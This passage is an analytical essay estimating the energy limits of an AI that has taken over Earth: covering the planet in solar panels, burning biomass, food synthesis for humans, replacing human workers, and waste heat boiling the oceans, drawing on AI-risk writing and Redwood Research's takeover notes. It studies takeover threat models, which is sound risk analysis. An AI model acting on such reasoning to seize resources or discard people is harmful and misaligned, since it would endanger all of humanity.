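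*Detectability of Solar Panels as a Technosignature* (Kopparapu, Kofman and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a telescope could detect solar panels on a planet around another star, as a sign of alien technology. It calculates that panels on all of the Earth's land would yield 804 terawatts (8 × 10^14 watts), about a seventh of the land figure above. It assumes 5.4 watts per square metre of ground, based on existing solar farms, where operators leave wide gaps between the rows so that panels don't shade each other. The calculation above assumes 37 watts because the panels lie edge to edge, as an AI that wanted all the light could arrange them.

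| What the AI covers | Electricity in watts | Compared with human energy use |
|---|---|---|
| All land, with gaps as in present solar farms (Kopparapu and colleagues) | 8.0 × 10^14 | about 40 times |
| All land, edge to edge, 20% efficient | 5.5 × 10^15 | about 275 times |
| Whole planet, edge to edge, 20% efficient | 1.9 × 10^16 | about 950 times |
| Whole planet, edge to edge, at the 68% limit | 6.4 × 10^16 | about 3,200 times |

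An economy the size of humanity's would have to double its energy use about ten times before it needed all the energy in the third row. Perfect panels would supply enough for less than two more doublings. The Sun's total output is about 20 billion times the figure in the third row, so no invention could make a covered Earth rival it. But even the figure in the first row would be an enormous increase for an AI that had just taken over.

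### Why Kopparapu and colleagues doubted that anyone would need so much

Kopparapu and colleagues calculated that solar panels on 2.4% of the Earth's land could have met all human energy use in 2022. They simulated panels covering that much land in the Sahara, then panels covering 23% of all land, an area about the size of Africa. An eight-metre space telescope would need several hundred hours to detect even the larger area of panels on an Earth-like planet 33 light-years away, seen from the best angle.

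Kopparapu and colleagues also doubted that any civilisation would need that much energy. They cited research suggesting that human well-being stops improving once people use about 75 gigajoules each per year, or a steady 2,400 watts. Ten billion people living at that level would need panels on 3% of the land, and thirty billion would need 8.9%. Better panels or fusion power would reduce the area, and a wish to avoid heating the planet would be another reason to limit energy use. They thought the view that life uses only the energy it needs to live well was probably closer to the truth than the view that it evolves to use all the energy it can get.

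This is a good argument about people, though not about a paperclip maximiser. Even for people, it holds only if energy use stops growing. Human energy use has grown by an average of 2.6% a year since 1850, and at that rate the panels would cover 23% of the land by 2110.

### What would limit the panels

#### The energy to make them

A solar panel's energy payback time is the time it takes to generate as much energy as was used to make it. Philipps and Warmuth estimate this at about one year, depending on the location, for a system that lasts about twenty years. A panel therefore generates roughly twenty times the energy used to make it.

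The usual calculation of energy payback time credits a panel with the fuel that power stations would have burned to make the same electricity, which is almost three units of fuel energy for each unit of electricity. An AI that ran its glass furnaces on solar power would not save that fuel. If all the energy used to make panels were heat supplied by electricity, the payback time would be nearly three years, and a panel would still return about seven times the energy invested.

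If a panel takes a year to generate the energy used to make it, making panels for the whole planet would take a year of their output, which equals nearly a thousand years of human energy use at the present rate. Existing power stations could supply enough energy only for the start of the project, so the AI would have to use its first panels to power the factories that made the rest.

#### The materials

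A typical panel weighs 11.6 kilograms per square metre, and about two-thirds of that is glass, according to Fraunhofer ISE. Covering the planet would take about six trillion tonnes of panels, which is the weight of a layer of rock about four millimetres thick over the same area. Most of the panels' weight would be oxygen, silicon and aluminium, the three most common elements in the Earth's crust.

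Some of the smaller ingredients are much harder to get. The silver paste that collects the current makes up only about 0.04% of a panel, or nearly five grams per square metre. Covering the whole planet would take more than two billion tonnes, while the world's mines produce about 25,000 tonnes of silver a year. Manufacturers can replace silver with copper or aluminium. But the panels already contain about 150 grams of copper per square metre, which for the whole planet would take more than 3,000 years to mine at the present rate. Aluminium, which power companies already use in overhead lines, would have to replace much of both metals.

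Scarcity also limits the choice of cell. The most efficient panel that works without concentrated sunlight converts 34.4% of the light that hits it into electricity, but its cells contain gallium, indium and germanium. The panel is also only a little larger than a sheet of typing paper. An AI trying to cover a planet would probably use less efficient cells made from more common elements.

#### Night and distance

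The total power from a covered Earth would be fairly steady because half the planet is always in sunlight, but any one place would still go dark every night. To supply a steady 37 watts through twelve hours of darkness, each square metre of panel would need about 0.44 kilowatt-hours of storage. Two or three kilograms of lithium batteries could hold that much, although supplying enough batteries for the whole planet would be a further problem.

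The AI could instead send power from the day side to the night side. The best long-distance lines lose about 3% per thousand kilometres, so a 10,000-kilometre line would lose roughly a quarter of the power. The AI could also stop some machines at night, which would make sense if they took few resources to build compared with batteries. But if its computer chips took a lot of resources to build, it would want to run them all the time. Each of these solutions would use up only part of the yield.

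#### Poor sites

Solar panels recover the energy used to make them faster in some countries than in others. pv magazine's *India offers fastest energy payback for rooftop PV* (2021) reported times of 0.44 years in India and 1.42 years in Canada for the same kind of Chinese-made panel. India's sunshine explains only part of the difference, because the calculation also counts the fuel a panel saves, which is greater where power stations are inefficient.

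Even the Canadian panel would generate about fourteen times the energy used to make it in twenty years. The Arctic gets roughly half the global average of sunlight, nearly all of it in summer, but a panel there could still generate as much energy as it took to make. The main problem with polar land is the long winter, because no ordinary battery could store enough energy to last through it.

The open ocean gets plenty of light, but waves, salt and storms make it a difficult place for solar panels. Builders have so far put floating panels mostly on calm water. The oceans cover 71% of the planet and would supply about the same share of its solar power. Without them, the AI would have only the 5.5 × 10^15 watts from land.

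Even where a solar panel would produce more energy than it took to build and install, the AI's robots might be better used building something else, such as panels in orbit. If the AI covered the sunniest half of the planet first, it would have more than half of the power that panels on Earth could collect, so covering the other half would less than double its supply.

### Burning the living world instead

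The AI could also burn living things as fuel. Nate Soares suggested this in *But why would the AI kill us?* and estimated from memory that they contain about as much energy per square metre as ten days of sunlight.

Published estimates of the world's biomass make the figure easy to check. In *The Biomass Distribution on Earth* (2018), Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated that living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, of which plants hold 450 billion, nearly all of it on land. The calculation for land runs as follows:

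1. Dividing 450 billion tonnes by the land area gives about 3 kilograms of carbon per square metre.
2. Carbon is about half of dry plant matter, so there are about 6 kilograms of dry matter on each square metre.
3. Dry plant matter releases about 19 megajoules per kilogram when it burns, which makes about 115 megajoules.
4. An average day brings about 16 megajoules of sunlight to the same square metre.

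Plants on land therefore hold about seven days' worth of sunlight. The figure for all living things, averaged over the whole globe, is about two and a half days, because the oceans contain little living matter for their size. Soares was roughly right about land. A dense forest would hold much more than ten days' worth, and a desert almost nothing.

A good power station turns about 40% of a fuel's energy into electricity, twice the share of sunlight that the panels would convert. Burning every living thing on Earth would therefore produce as much electricity as a fully covered Earth would generate in about five days. On an average square metre of land, a panel would generate as much electricity in two weeks as burning the plants there would, and it could then keep running for twenty years.

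The fuel would matter more to a human-sized economy, which could run on it for about thirty years. An AI that had just taken over might therefore want it, but it would first have to cut, dry and transport about 900 billion tonnes of plant matter, a hundred times the roughly nine billion tonnes of coal that miners dig up each year. Known reserves of coal, oil and gas hold roughly twice as much energy as all living things, and people have already built mines, wells and pipelines to extract them. By the time an AI had enough machines to harvest the world's forests quickly, its economy would probably have grown so large that burning them would make little difference.

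Soares replies to this kind of comparison that an AI can harvest both the Sun and the forests, so the forests only need to yield more energy than it takes to collect them. Even a slight speed-up could matter to an AI with vast ambitions, because the universe's expansion is carrying galaxies out of reach. In the comments, Paul Christiano accepted that burning the living world would let an AI develop slightly faster, but said the gain was negligible compared with the time it could save by industrialising without regard for the Earth's climate.

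## Why an AI would make food at all, and how much it would need

A paperclip maximiser that no longer needed people would never build a food synthesiser, because the synthesiser would turn electricity that could run a computer into food that no machine can use. An AI that makes food must want somebody to stay alive, and how much it makes depends on why it wants that.

An AI might keep people as workers, in which case it would make only as much food as they needed to keep working. It might instead aim to keep the present population alive, perhaps because its developers trained it to prevent deaths and it applied that goal too literally. It would then need a reliable supply for about eight billion people, plus emergency stocks, but no more. Or it might aim to have as many living humans as possible, or as many happy ones. It would then always have a use for more food, because more food would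 let it support more people.

### Making food without farms

Crops store only about 1% of the solar energy that falls on them, according to Hann, Overa and colleagues (2022). About half of the energy arrives at wavelengths that plants can't use, another 5% escapes the leaves, and the chemistry of photosynthesis loses about 42%.

People get even less than that, because they don't eat the stalks and roots, and most fields lie bare for part of the year. An average square metre of maize yields 2,640 kilocalories a year, according to *Photovoltaic-driven microbial protein production can use land and sunlight more efficiently* (Leger, Matassa and colleagues, 2021). That is about 0.2% of the average sunlight at the Earth's surface. Sugar beet, the staple crop that yields the most calories, reaches about 0.3%.

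A solar panel uses more of the spectrum and works in every season. The hard part is turning its electricity into something edible. One way is to feed bacteria on hydrogen, and Leger and colleagues calculated how much food this would yield. They didn't build a plant, but they took the efficiency of each step from published measurements:

1. A solar farm turns about 5% of the sunlight on its land into electricity. This figure comes from records of more than 600 real farms. It is much lower than a panel's efficiency, mostly because of the gaps between rows.
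2. An electrolyser uses the electricity to split water, and about 70% of the energy ends up in hydrogen.
3. Bacteria use the hydrogen as fuel and build their cells from carbon dioxide. About 32% of the hydrogen's energy ends up in the cells.
4. A filter keeps the protein, which holds about 55% of the energy in the cells, and discards the rest.

The filter is mainly for removing nucleic acids, the material of genes, because the human body turns them into uric acid, and too much uric acid causes gout. Farm animals have an enzyme that breaks uric acid down, so they can eat the bacteria whole. Between 17% and 36% of the electricity goes to supporting steps such as capturing carbon dioxide from the air, making fertiliser, and stirring and drying the bacteria. After all these losses, the best versions of the system store about 0.8% of the energy in sunlight as animal feed or 0.4% as human food.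 A route that uses methanol instead of hydrogen is about as efficient.

In a sunny place, one hectare of this system would make 15 tonnes of protein a year, enough to meet the protein needs of more than 500 people. A hectare of soybeans meets the protein needs of 40. The advantage is smaller for total calories, because protein is only a small part of a normal diet. Fifteen tonnes of protein contain enough calories for about 80 people, while a hectare of average sugar beet provides enough for about 60. Neither figure describes a real diet, since nobody could live on protein or sugar alone. But an AI that had to feed people would care about total calories, and by that measure the published system is only modestly better than the best crop.

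The other main approach uses acetate, which makes vinegar sour. Hann and colleagues used one electrolyser to turn carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide and a second to turn the carbon monoxide into acetate. The process turned 57% of the carbon dioxide that reacted into acetate. They used the resulting liquid to grow algae, yeast and a mushroom-producing fungus in complete darkness. They calculated that the process, powered by ordinary silicon panels, would store 4% of the sunlight's energy in algae, about four times what crops store. For yeast the improvement would be almost eighteenfold, because yeast is usually fed sugar from crops.

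Whole plants are harder to grow on acetate. Nine kinds, including rice, tomatoes and peas, took it up and built its carbon into sugars and proteins, but lettuce given enough acetate to affect its weight mostly grew worse. *Electro-agriculture*, a 2024 proposal by Crandall, Harland-Dunaway and colleagues for farming this way, explains why. An adult plant burns acetate for energy and releases both of its carbon atoms as carbon dioxide, leaving no carbon for growth. A germinating seed has a chemical shortcut that saves the carbon, but the plant stops using it once it has leaves. Genetic engineers would have to switch it back on. Until they do, the food grown this way would be limited to algae, yeast and fungus, which might be acceptable to an AI that only wanted to keep people alive.

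Later work has simplified the equipment. *Toward Solar-Powered Growth of Autotrophic Escherichia coli Using Photoelectrochemistry*, from 2026, describes an artificial leaf that sits in the same liquid as the bacteria it feeds. The leaf uses sunlight to turn carbon dioxide into formate, another simple carbon compound, which the bacteria grow on. The device ran for 20 hours without outside electricity, but its working area was only a quarter of a square centimetre. Crandall and colleagues describe a larger test, a prototype acetate system for feeding four astronauts. NASA ranked it among the top three entries in a competition. So food synthesisers exist, but nobody has yet used one to feed a town.

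### How much land eight billion people would need

At 100 watts each, eight billion people need 800 gigawatts of food. Yudkowsky uses the same figure to argue that an AI that cared about people could keep them alive on a small fraction of the Earth's sunlight. At 4% efficiency, the area works out as follows:

1. An average square metre of the Earth's surface receives 185 watts of sunlight, which would become 7.4 watts of food.
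2. One person therefore needs about 13.5 square metres, the size of a bedroom.
3. Eight billion people need about 108,000 square kilometres, slightly less than the area of Bulgaria. This is 0.07% of the world's land.

The 4% figure is somewhat too high. Hann and colleagues counted the losses in the panels, the electrolysers and the algae, but not the energy needed to capture carbon dioxide from the air or to stir and harvest the algae. They also counted all the energy in the algae, whether or not a person could digest it. The losses they list add up to 97%, which would leave 3% rather than 4%.

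Leger and colleagues did count the supporting jobs, but they assumed solar farms with wide gaps between the panels. If an AI laid the panels edge to edge and got 20% efficiency, four times the farms' figure, the overall efficiency would also rise about fourfold, to 1.6% for pure protein and 3.2% for whole bacteria. A real food plant would probably fall between the two, because it could keep the fats and carbohydrates and remove only the nucleic acids.

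| Process | Sunlight stored in food | Area to feed eight billion people | People a covered Earth could feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein from bacteria, present solar farms (Leger and colleagues) | 0.4% | 1,080,000 km² | 4 trillion |
| Protein from bacteria, panels edge to edge | 1.6% | 270,000 km² | 15 trillion |
| Whole bacteria, panels edge to edge | 3.2% | 135,000 km² | 30 trillion |
| Algae fed on acetate (Hann and colleagues) | 4% | 108,000 km² | 38 trillion |

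Even in the first row, feeding everyone takes less than 1% of the land. Crandall and colleagues estimated that growing all the food in the United States this way would cut the country's farmland by 88%, from 1.2 billion acres to 0.14 billion. The remaining land is still about 570,000 square kilometres for one country, five times the area in the last row. But their estimate is for replacing the current American food supply, which is far more than Americans need to survive.

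Electricity would be a bigger burden than land, at least at first. If solar panels turn 20% of sunlight into electricity and the whole process turns 4% of sunlight into food, each watt of food takes five watts of electricity. Feeding humanity would therefore take about 4,000 gigawatts of electricity, slightly more than the world now generates. An AI that had just taken over would do better to leave the farms alone, since they already work and use sunlight directly.

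This would change if the AI came to want the farmland. Agriculture takes up more than a third of the world's land, so moving food production into factories would free several hundred times the area that the factories' solar panels would need. *Microbial Proteins*, a 2025 review, argues that microbes need 10 to 100 times less land than livestock, so using them for food could save forests. An AI that had to keep eight billion people alive but wanted as much electricity as possible could use the same technology to feed them, then cover the former farmland and nearly everything else with solar panels.

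An AI could therefore both cover the Earth and build food synthesisers, but in most versions of the scenario it covers the planet for some other purpose and the food plant is a minor installation.

### An AI that wants as many people as possible

Only an AI whose goal was the largest possible population would have reason to make food everywhere. Covering the whole planet would yield about 3.8 × 10^15 watts of food at 4% overall efficiency, enough for about 40 trillion people, or nearly 5,000 times today's population. If the panels reached their 68% efficiency limit and the chemistry stayed the same, there would be enough food for about 120 trillion.

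Most estimates of how many people the Earth can support are far lower. Cohen (2024), in *Can Earth support 4 billion people sustainably and well?*, describes a review of 66 estimates, half of which fall between 4 billion and 16 billion. Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues (2026), in *Earth has surpassed its sustainable human carrying capacity*, argue that there are already too many people. These estimates mostly concern people who want a decent life on a planet with working ecosystems. Cohen lists eleven questions that anyone making such an estimate has to answer, including what people want to eat, how much inequality they will accept and whether they value parks or parking lots. An AI maximising only the number of living humans could ignore nearly all of these questions.

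Estimates that also ignore them are closer to 40 trillion people. Goff (2025) reports in *Theoretical Limits to Growth* that Binder and colleagues arrived at "tens of trillions" in 2020 by assuming ideal technology and taking photosynthesis as the limit. Goff also cites a 1967 calculation by C. T. de Wit, which gave about one trillion if people needed no living space, but only 146 billion if each person took 750 square metres away from farming. An AI could avoid most of that loss because people can live under solar panels more easily than under crops.

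The British physicist John Fremlin went much further in a 1964 *New Scientist* article. He supposed that the population would go on doubling every 37 years and asked what would finally stop it. TIME, which thought Fremlin was only half joking, summarised the stages. First, people exterminate wildlife, give up meat and replace life in the sea with plankton. These steps feed about 3 trillion people. Giant mirrors in orbit then warm the poles and allow five times as many. After that, people synthesise food from energy, minerals and waste, including human corpses. Body heat finally stops the growth at 60,000 trillion people, or 120 per square metre, living in buildings 2,000 storeys high.

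Fremlin's limit is about 1,500 times the 40 trillion people that sunlight could feed. At 100 watts each, his population would need 6 × 10^18 watts of food, about 35 times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so it could live only on nuclear power or energy brought in from space. Badescu and Cathcart's *Environmental thermodynamic limitations on global human population* (2006) puts the heat limit far lower, at 300 to 1,700 trillion people. Even this is more than panels on the ground could feed, so an AI that relied on them would run out of food before body heat limited the population.

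The 40 trillion people in the calculation would use the covered planet's whole electricity output just to eat, leaving none for lights, pumps, ventilation or medicine. If each person needed another 500 watts for these, the number would fall by half. Goff cites an estimate that a present-day American uses about 11,000 watts, and at that standard the planet could support only about 1.6 trillion people.

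An AI that counted living humans would therefore try to minimise the energy each one used. It might prefer small people who rarely moved, because saving ten watts on each would leave enough energy to support another 4 trillion. An AI that counted happy humans would have to use more energy on each, unless it found a drug or a change to the brain that kept them happy in the dark.

The birth rate would also limit how much food was needed. Growing from 8 billion people to 40 trillion takes a little over twelve doublings, or about 450 years at Fremlin's rate of one doubling every 37 years. Until then, most of a planet-wide food plant would be making food for people who did not exist yet. An AI with artificial wombs could fill the planet much faster, though it would still have to raise the children or find a way to make them grow up sooner.

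### Whether it would prefer simulated people

Such an AI could instead simulate people on computers, and simulated people would need no food, water or air. Goff cites Bostrom's estimates that the reachable universe could support at least 10^34 years of human life if the people are biological and at least 10^54 if they are simulated. An AI that counted both kinds of people equally would therefore have little reason to support biological ones.

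But the AI's goal determines whether simulated people count, and greater intelligence wouldn't change the answer. If Arbital's imagined time machine counted beating human hearts instead of paperclips, a universe full of simulated people would score zero. A good argument that simulated people are people might change a human's mind, but the AI might understand the argument perfectly, even agree that the English word "people" includes them, and still have no reason to act on it.

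It is hard to predict which kind of goal training would produce. Every person in an AI's training data has had a body, so "keep human bodies alive" and "keep human minds going" would have led to nearly the same behaviour throughout training. The two goals would lead to clearly different behaviour only once the AI could build simulations of human minds.

A simulated person might also count partially towards the goal. What the AI does would then depend on how much electricity each kind of person needs. A living person needs about 500 watts, because each watt of food takes five watts of electricity to make. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives a rough starting point for the simulated person. Carlsmith thought that 10^15 operations per second were more likely than not enough to do what a brain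 does, but considered anything from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 10^15 operations per second. It draws 700 watts, or about 1,300 with its share of the rest of the server.

On those figures, a covered Earth could run only about 15 trillion simulated people, fewer than the 40 trillion living ones it could feed. Faithfully simulating a particular brain might also take far more computing than matching its abilities. But the energy efficiency of AI chips has doubled roughly every two or three years, and six doublings from the H100 would cut the power needed for each simulated person to about 20 watts, as little as a human brain uses. The AI could then run 25 simulated people on the electricity that feeds one living person. It would build computers if its goal counted each simulation as a tenth of a person, but food plants if it counted each as a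 hundredth.

A superintelligence would presumably get through those six doublings quickly, so the reply about simulations is a good one if simulations count for much toward the AI's goal. Simulating people would make the food synthesisers unnecessary, but it wouldn't give the AI a reason to spare the land, because simulated people need electricity too.

### Human workers and their competitors

An AI short of electricity might seem to have good reason to use the world's eight billion people as workers, because a human brain runs on 20 watts. An H100 with its share of the server uses 65 times as much power and, if Carlsmith's middle estimate for the brain is right, does no more computing than a brain does.

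However, the AI can't feed a brain without feeding the rest of the body, which needs 100 watts of food, and making that food takes 500 watts of electricity. The body needs energy all week, so someone who works 40 hours a week uses about 2,100 watt-hours of electricity for each hour of work, compared with 1,300 for the chip, which works all the time. A cruel AI that demanded 100 hours a week would reduce the worker's figure to 840. These figures leave out housing, heating and the food each worker eats in the fifteen years or so before they can work. Human and machine thought therefore already use about the same amount of energy, within the very wide uncertainty about the brain's computing power, and only the machines are becoming much more efficient.

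Machines have a clearer advantage in physical work. The food plant loses four-fifths of the electricity it uses, and muscles turn only about a quarter of the energy they use into movement. About 5% of the electricity therefore ends up as movement, and less after counting the energy the body uses at rest. An electric motor turns about 90% of its electricity into movement.

Besides supplying energy, people can do jobs that machines can't, and some argue that an AI would benefit from human ideas because people think differently from it. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, another page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, answers that a superintelligence could get more variety by designing many different AI minds, which would also take less energy to run. It gives the example of chess, where a human helped by a computer plays better than a human alone but worse than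 the computer alone. Chess is a narrow case, and the page gives no figures for the energy claim, but it is hard to name a mental task that a superintelligence would remain unable to do.

Economists have a more careful argument for keeping people employed, the law of comparative advantage. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still gains by hiring one, because typing would take time away from operating. Similarly, an AI that was better than people at everything might still gain by leaving some jobs to them. Yudkowsky replies that the law assumes the worker's existence. It shows that a trade can benefit both sides, but not that the weaker side will earn enough to live on. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but owners sent many of them to slaughter because the work no longer paid for the hay. An AI would compare what a person produces with what it could do with the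 same 500 watts and the land that person occupies.

People would be most useful to the AI just after a takeover, when it had plenty of computers but few robots. It would need workers to run the mines, repair the power lines and build the first robot factories, and it could draw on eight billion people. But farms would already be feeding those people, so the AI would have little reason to build food synthesisers. By the time it had enough factories to make food from electricity on a large scale, the same factories could be making robots to replace the workers.

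## What the waste heat would do to the planet

Whether an AI uses electricity to run computers or to make food, nearly all the energy ends up as heat. A factory can pass its waste heat to the air or a river, but the planet can lose heat only by radiating infrared light to space. A large enough economy would therefore warm the Earth, even if it burned no coal, oil or gas.

### The radiation balance

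A square metre of surface radiates at most σT^4 watts, where T is its temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius above absolute zero, which is −273 °C) and σ is 5.67 × 10^−8. A 1% rise in T therefore increases the radiation by about 4%. A planet that takes in more heat than it radiates warms until the two match.

On average, the Earth absorbs about 238 of the 340 watts of sunlight that arrive above each square metre. A surface radiates 238 watts per square metre at a temperature of

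T = (238 ÷ (5.67 × 10^−8))^(1/4) ≈ 254 K,

or about −19 °C. Physicists call this the Earth's effective temperature. The ground and sea are warmer, at an average of about 288 K (15 °C), because greenhouse gases absorb much of the infrared light from the surface and send part of it back down.

Human energy use, spread over the whole planet, comes to 0.04 watts per square metre. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, compare this with the 2.7 watts per square metre of extra heating from the greenhouse gases people have emitted. Waste heat is therefore a trivial part of present global warming.

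If energy use from sources other than sunlight rose a thousandfold, it would add about 40 watts of heat per square metre. The Earth would then have to radiate 278 watts per square metre, which requires an effective temperature of about 264 K, ten degrees higher than now. Balbi and Lingam's method, which holds the greenhouse effect at its present strength, gives about 11 degrees of warming at the surface.

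The real warming would be greater, because warm air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas, and melting ice uncovers darker ground. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.7 watts per square metre, and in climate models this causes around three degrees of warming. At that rate, 7.4 watts of waste heat would warm the planet by six degrees. Balbi and Lingam cite warming of that size as possibly enough to collapse the world's biodiversity if it happened quickly. Human energy use would release that much heat at about 190 times its present level, which it would reach in fewer than eight doublings.

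### Why the source of the energy matters

Most of the sunlight a solar panel catches would have warmed the Earth anyway. The panel turns some of it into electricity, which becomes heat wherever the AI uses it. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) therefore calls solar power thermodynamically safe, while fossil fuels and nuclear power add new heat.

Solar panels are darker than most land, so they reflect less sunlight back to space. *Photovoltaic fields largely outperform afforestation efficiency in global climate change mitigation strategies* found that a solar field in a desert reflected 17% of the sunlight, while the bare desert reflected 38%. The drop is usually much smaller. The review *A mosaic of microclimates* reports that the share of sunlight reflected fell by an average of only 1.6 percentage points across 116 solar sites around the world. Panels in cities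 can reflect more light than the surfaces they cover. The open sea already absorbs more than 90% of the light that reaches it, so panels there would make little difference.

Balbi and Lingam consider the extreme case of a perfectly black Earth that absorbs all 340 watts of sunlight per square metre. Its effective temperature would be about 278 K (5 °C), but the greenhouse effect would make the surface much hotter. A wet planet may be unable to radiate 340 watts per square metre at all, in which case it would keep warming and the sea could boil.

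#### The limit on how much heat can escape

*The Runaway Greenhouse* (Goldblatt and Watson, 2012) explains why a planet with oceans can radiate only so much heat. As the sea warms, more water evaporates, until the vapour blocks nearly all infrared light from below. Heat then escapes only from a layer high in the atmosphere. Further warming adds vapour beneath that layer but does not change its temperature, so the planet radiates no more than before. Goldblatt and Watson put the maximum at roughly 285 to 300 watts per square metre.

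A planet that takes in more than this limit keeps warming until its whole ocean has evaporated and its surface reaches about 1,400 K, hot enough to glow at wavelengths that pass through steam. A perfectly black Earth would take in well over the limit.

Panels on the ground could not make the Earth perfectly black, though, because the atmosphere reflects 75 watts per square metre of sunlight before it reaches them. Perfectly black panels over the whole planet would add only the 25 watts that the surface now reflects. That would raise the heat the Earth absorbs to about 265 watts per square metre, which is still below the limit. But an extra 25 watts is equivalent to almost seven doublings of carbon dioxide, or about 20 degrees of warming if the climate kept responding at the same rate.

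Losing clouds could make the warming worse. Goldblatt and Watson estimate that removing all low cloud would add 25 watts, which together with black panels would be enough to pass the lower estimate of the limit. Panels on the sea would block the evaporation that supplies the clouds, but they would also reduce the water vapour that causes the limit. We can't tell from this simple sum which effect would be larger.

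The limit is uncertain. *Absence of a Runaway Greenhouse Limit on Lava Planets* (2025) cites earlier models that put it at 276 and 293 watts per square metre, and *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* (2026) gives a range of 280 to 310. Those models treat the atmosphere as a single column of air. In *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets* (2013), Leconte, Forget and colleagues simulated the whole globe and found that dry air over the subtropics lets extra heat out. In their model, the runaway began only when average sunlight rose from 341 to about 375 watts per square metre.

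#### Fusion and fission

Nuclear power has no such ceiling, because it releases energy that would otherwise stay in atomic nuclei. *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon*, a study of planets heated from inside by their stars' gravity, treats this heat as equivalent to absorbed sunlight. Heat from a fusion plant would count in the same way.

The Earth could shed about 45 watts per square metre more than it does now before reaching Goldblatt and Watson's lower estimate. Over the whole surface, that is 2.3 × 10^16 watts, or 1,150 times human energy use. Ordinary solar panels covering the whole planet would generate about 1.9 × 10^16 watts of electricity. If an AI got the same electricity from fusion plants that turned 40% of their heat into power, the plants would release 93 watts of heat per square metre, about twice the extra heat the planet could shed. Covering the Earth with solar panels would heat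 it much less than generating the same power from fusion.

### Boiling the oceans

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* lists the industrial expansion of a takeover AI among the main ways that people might die, and suggests boiling oceans as one possible cause. The energy this would take is easy to estimate:

1. The oceans hold about 1.35 × 10^21 kilograms of water, at an average temperature of roughly 4 °C.
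2. Heating it all to 100 °C would take about 0.5 × 10^27 joules.
3. Turning it into steam would take another 3.1 × 10^27 joules, for a total of about 3.6 × 10^27.

Goldblatt and Watson point out that steam from the oceans would raise the air pressure, and with it the boiling point, so some liquid would remain until the water reached 374 °C, rather than all of it boiling away at 100 °C. The energy needed to vaporise the oceans is similar either way.

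In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) estimate that all the world's coal, oil and gas, plus its uranium as today's reactors use it, would provide less than a five-thousandth of the energy needed to boil the oceans. Deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that could fuel fusion reactors, could provide far more. They estimate that the deuterium in seawater could release 1.58 × 10^31 joules, enough to boil the oceans more than 4,000 times.

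The time depends on how fast the AI released the energy. The table assumes that the planet can radiate an extra 2.3 × 10^16 watts, and that all heat beyond that goes into the water.

| Non-solar power in watts | Compared with human energy use | Time to boil the oceans |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^16 | 1,000 times | never |
| 4 × 10^16 | 2,000 times | about 6,700 years |
| 2 × 10^17 | 10,000 times | about 640 years |
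| 2 × 10^19 | 1 million times | just under 6 years |
| 2 × 10^21 | 100 million times | about 3 weeks |

In an online discussion about where the phrase came from, one participant calculated that ten billion people with 16 kilograms of active nanotechnology each would produce enough heat to melt the polar ice caps, and thought that about a hundred times as much would boil the oceans. The heat from the nanotechnology would be about 80 times human energy use, or 3 watts per square metre, slightly more than the heating from greenhouse gases today. It could melt the ice caps, but only slowly. At a hundred times that power, boiling the oceans would take about 800 years.

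Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied that fusion could supply the energy, and that boiling the oceans would make sense for a technologically mature civilisation that wanted to expand as fast as possible. But Greenblatt's median guess was that this would save only several days compared with building industry in space, though a few months seemed plausible. Greenblatt expected the oceans to survive, partly because boiling them would save so little time and partly because human wishes would probably carry some weight even after a takeover. An AI in conflict with rivals might be less patient, but Greenblatt expected such conflicts to be over by then.

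The table partly supports Greenblatt's doubts. Boiling the oceans within a few years would take about a million times the power humanity uses now, and an AI with that much industry could presumably launch much of it into space. Seawater would also work as a coolant only once. After it had boiled away, a planet releasing a million times as much heat as humanity does now would have an effective temperature of about 900 K, too hot for most machinery.

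Using about 190 times as much energy as humans do would warm the Earth by six degrees, which might collapse the biosphere. The oceans could survive more than 1,000 times human energy use. An AI could therefore kill nearly everything in the oceans even if it stopped expanding on Earth long before they boiled.

### Two forecasts from 2026

*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) warns that heat will push the planet past a critical threshold of 1.5 °C above pre-industrial temperatures in less than 6.5 years, and proposes AI's waste heat as a new "planetary boundary". The planet is now about 0.3 °C below that threshold, and Zhu and Zhu calculate that it can absorb 1.42 × 10^23 joules before reaching it. The Earth currently takes in 2.19 × 10^22 joules a year more than it radiates, and at that rate it would absorb the full amount in about 6.5 years.

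Zhu and Zhu's calculation does not include the heat from AI. They assume that the Earth will go on gaining heat at the present rate, and it is gaining heat mainly because greenhouse gases hold it in, so their result is a forecast of ordinary global warming. They also describe 1.5 degrees of warming as the start of an irreversible ecological collapse, whereas climate scientists generally expect the risks to keep growing as the planet warms, with no sudden jump at that point.

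A second scenario does involve AI, with unrestrained computing shortening the countdown to four or five years. Zhu and Zhu's figures imply that computers would have to release, on average and starting now, 10 to 22 times as much heat as all human energy use does today. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that AI used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. No plausible building programme could add enough computing in time.

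Nachtrieb and Smith's own forecast looks further ahead. They define the "Kelvin limit" as the point at which waste heat brings the Earth's surface to 373 K, the boiling point of water at normal pressure. With steady exponential growth, the time to reach it is

t = k ÷ r,

where r is the yearly growth rate and k is the natural logarithm of how many times over energy use can grow first. They calculate that k is about 10, which corresponds to growth of 22,000 times. The limit is then 1,000 years away at 1% growth, 333 years at 3%, and 67 years at 15%, the recent growth rate of AI's electricity use.

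The 67-year figure comes from applying AI's growth rate to all of humanity's energy use from the first year. AI accounts for roughly a four-hundredth of that use, so starting from AI's share alone would add about 40 years.

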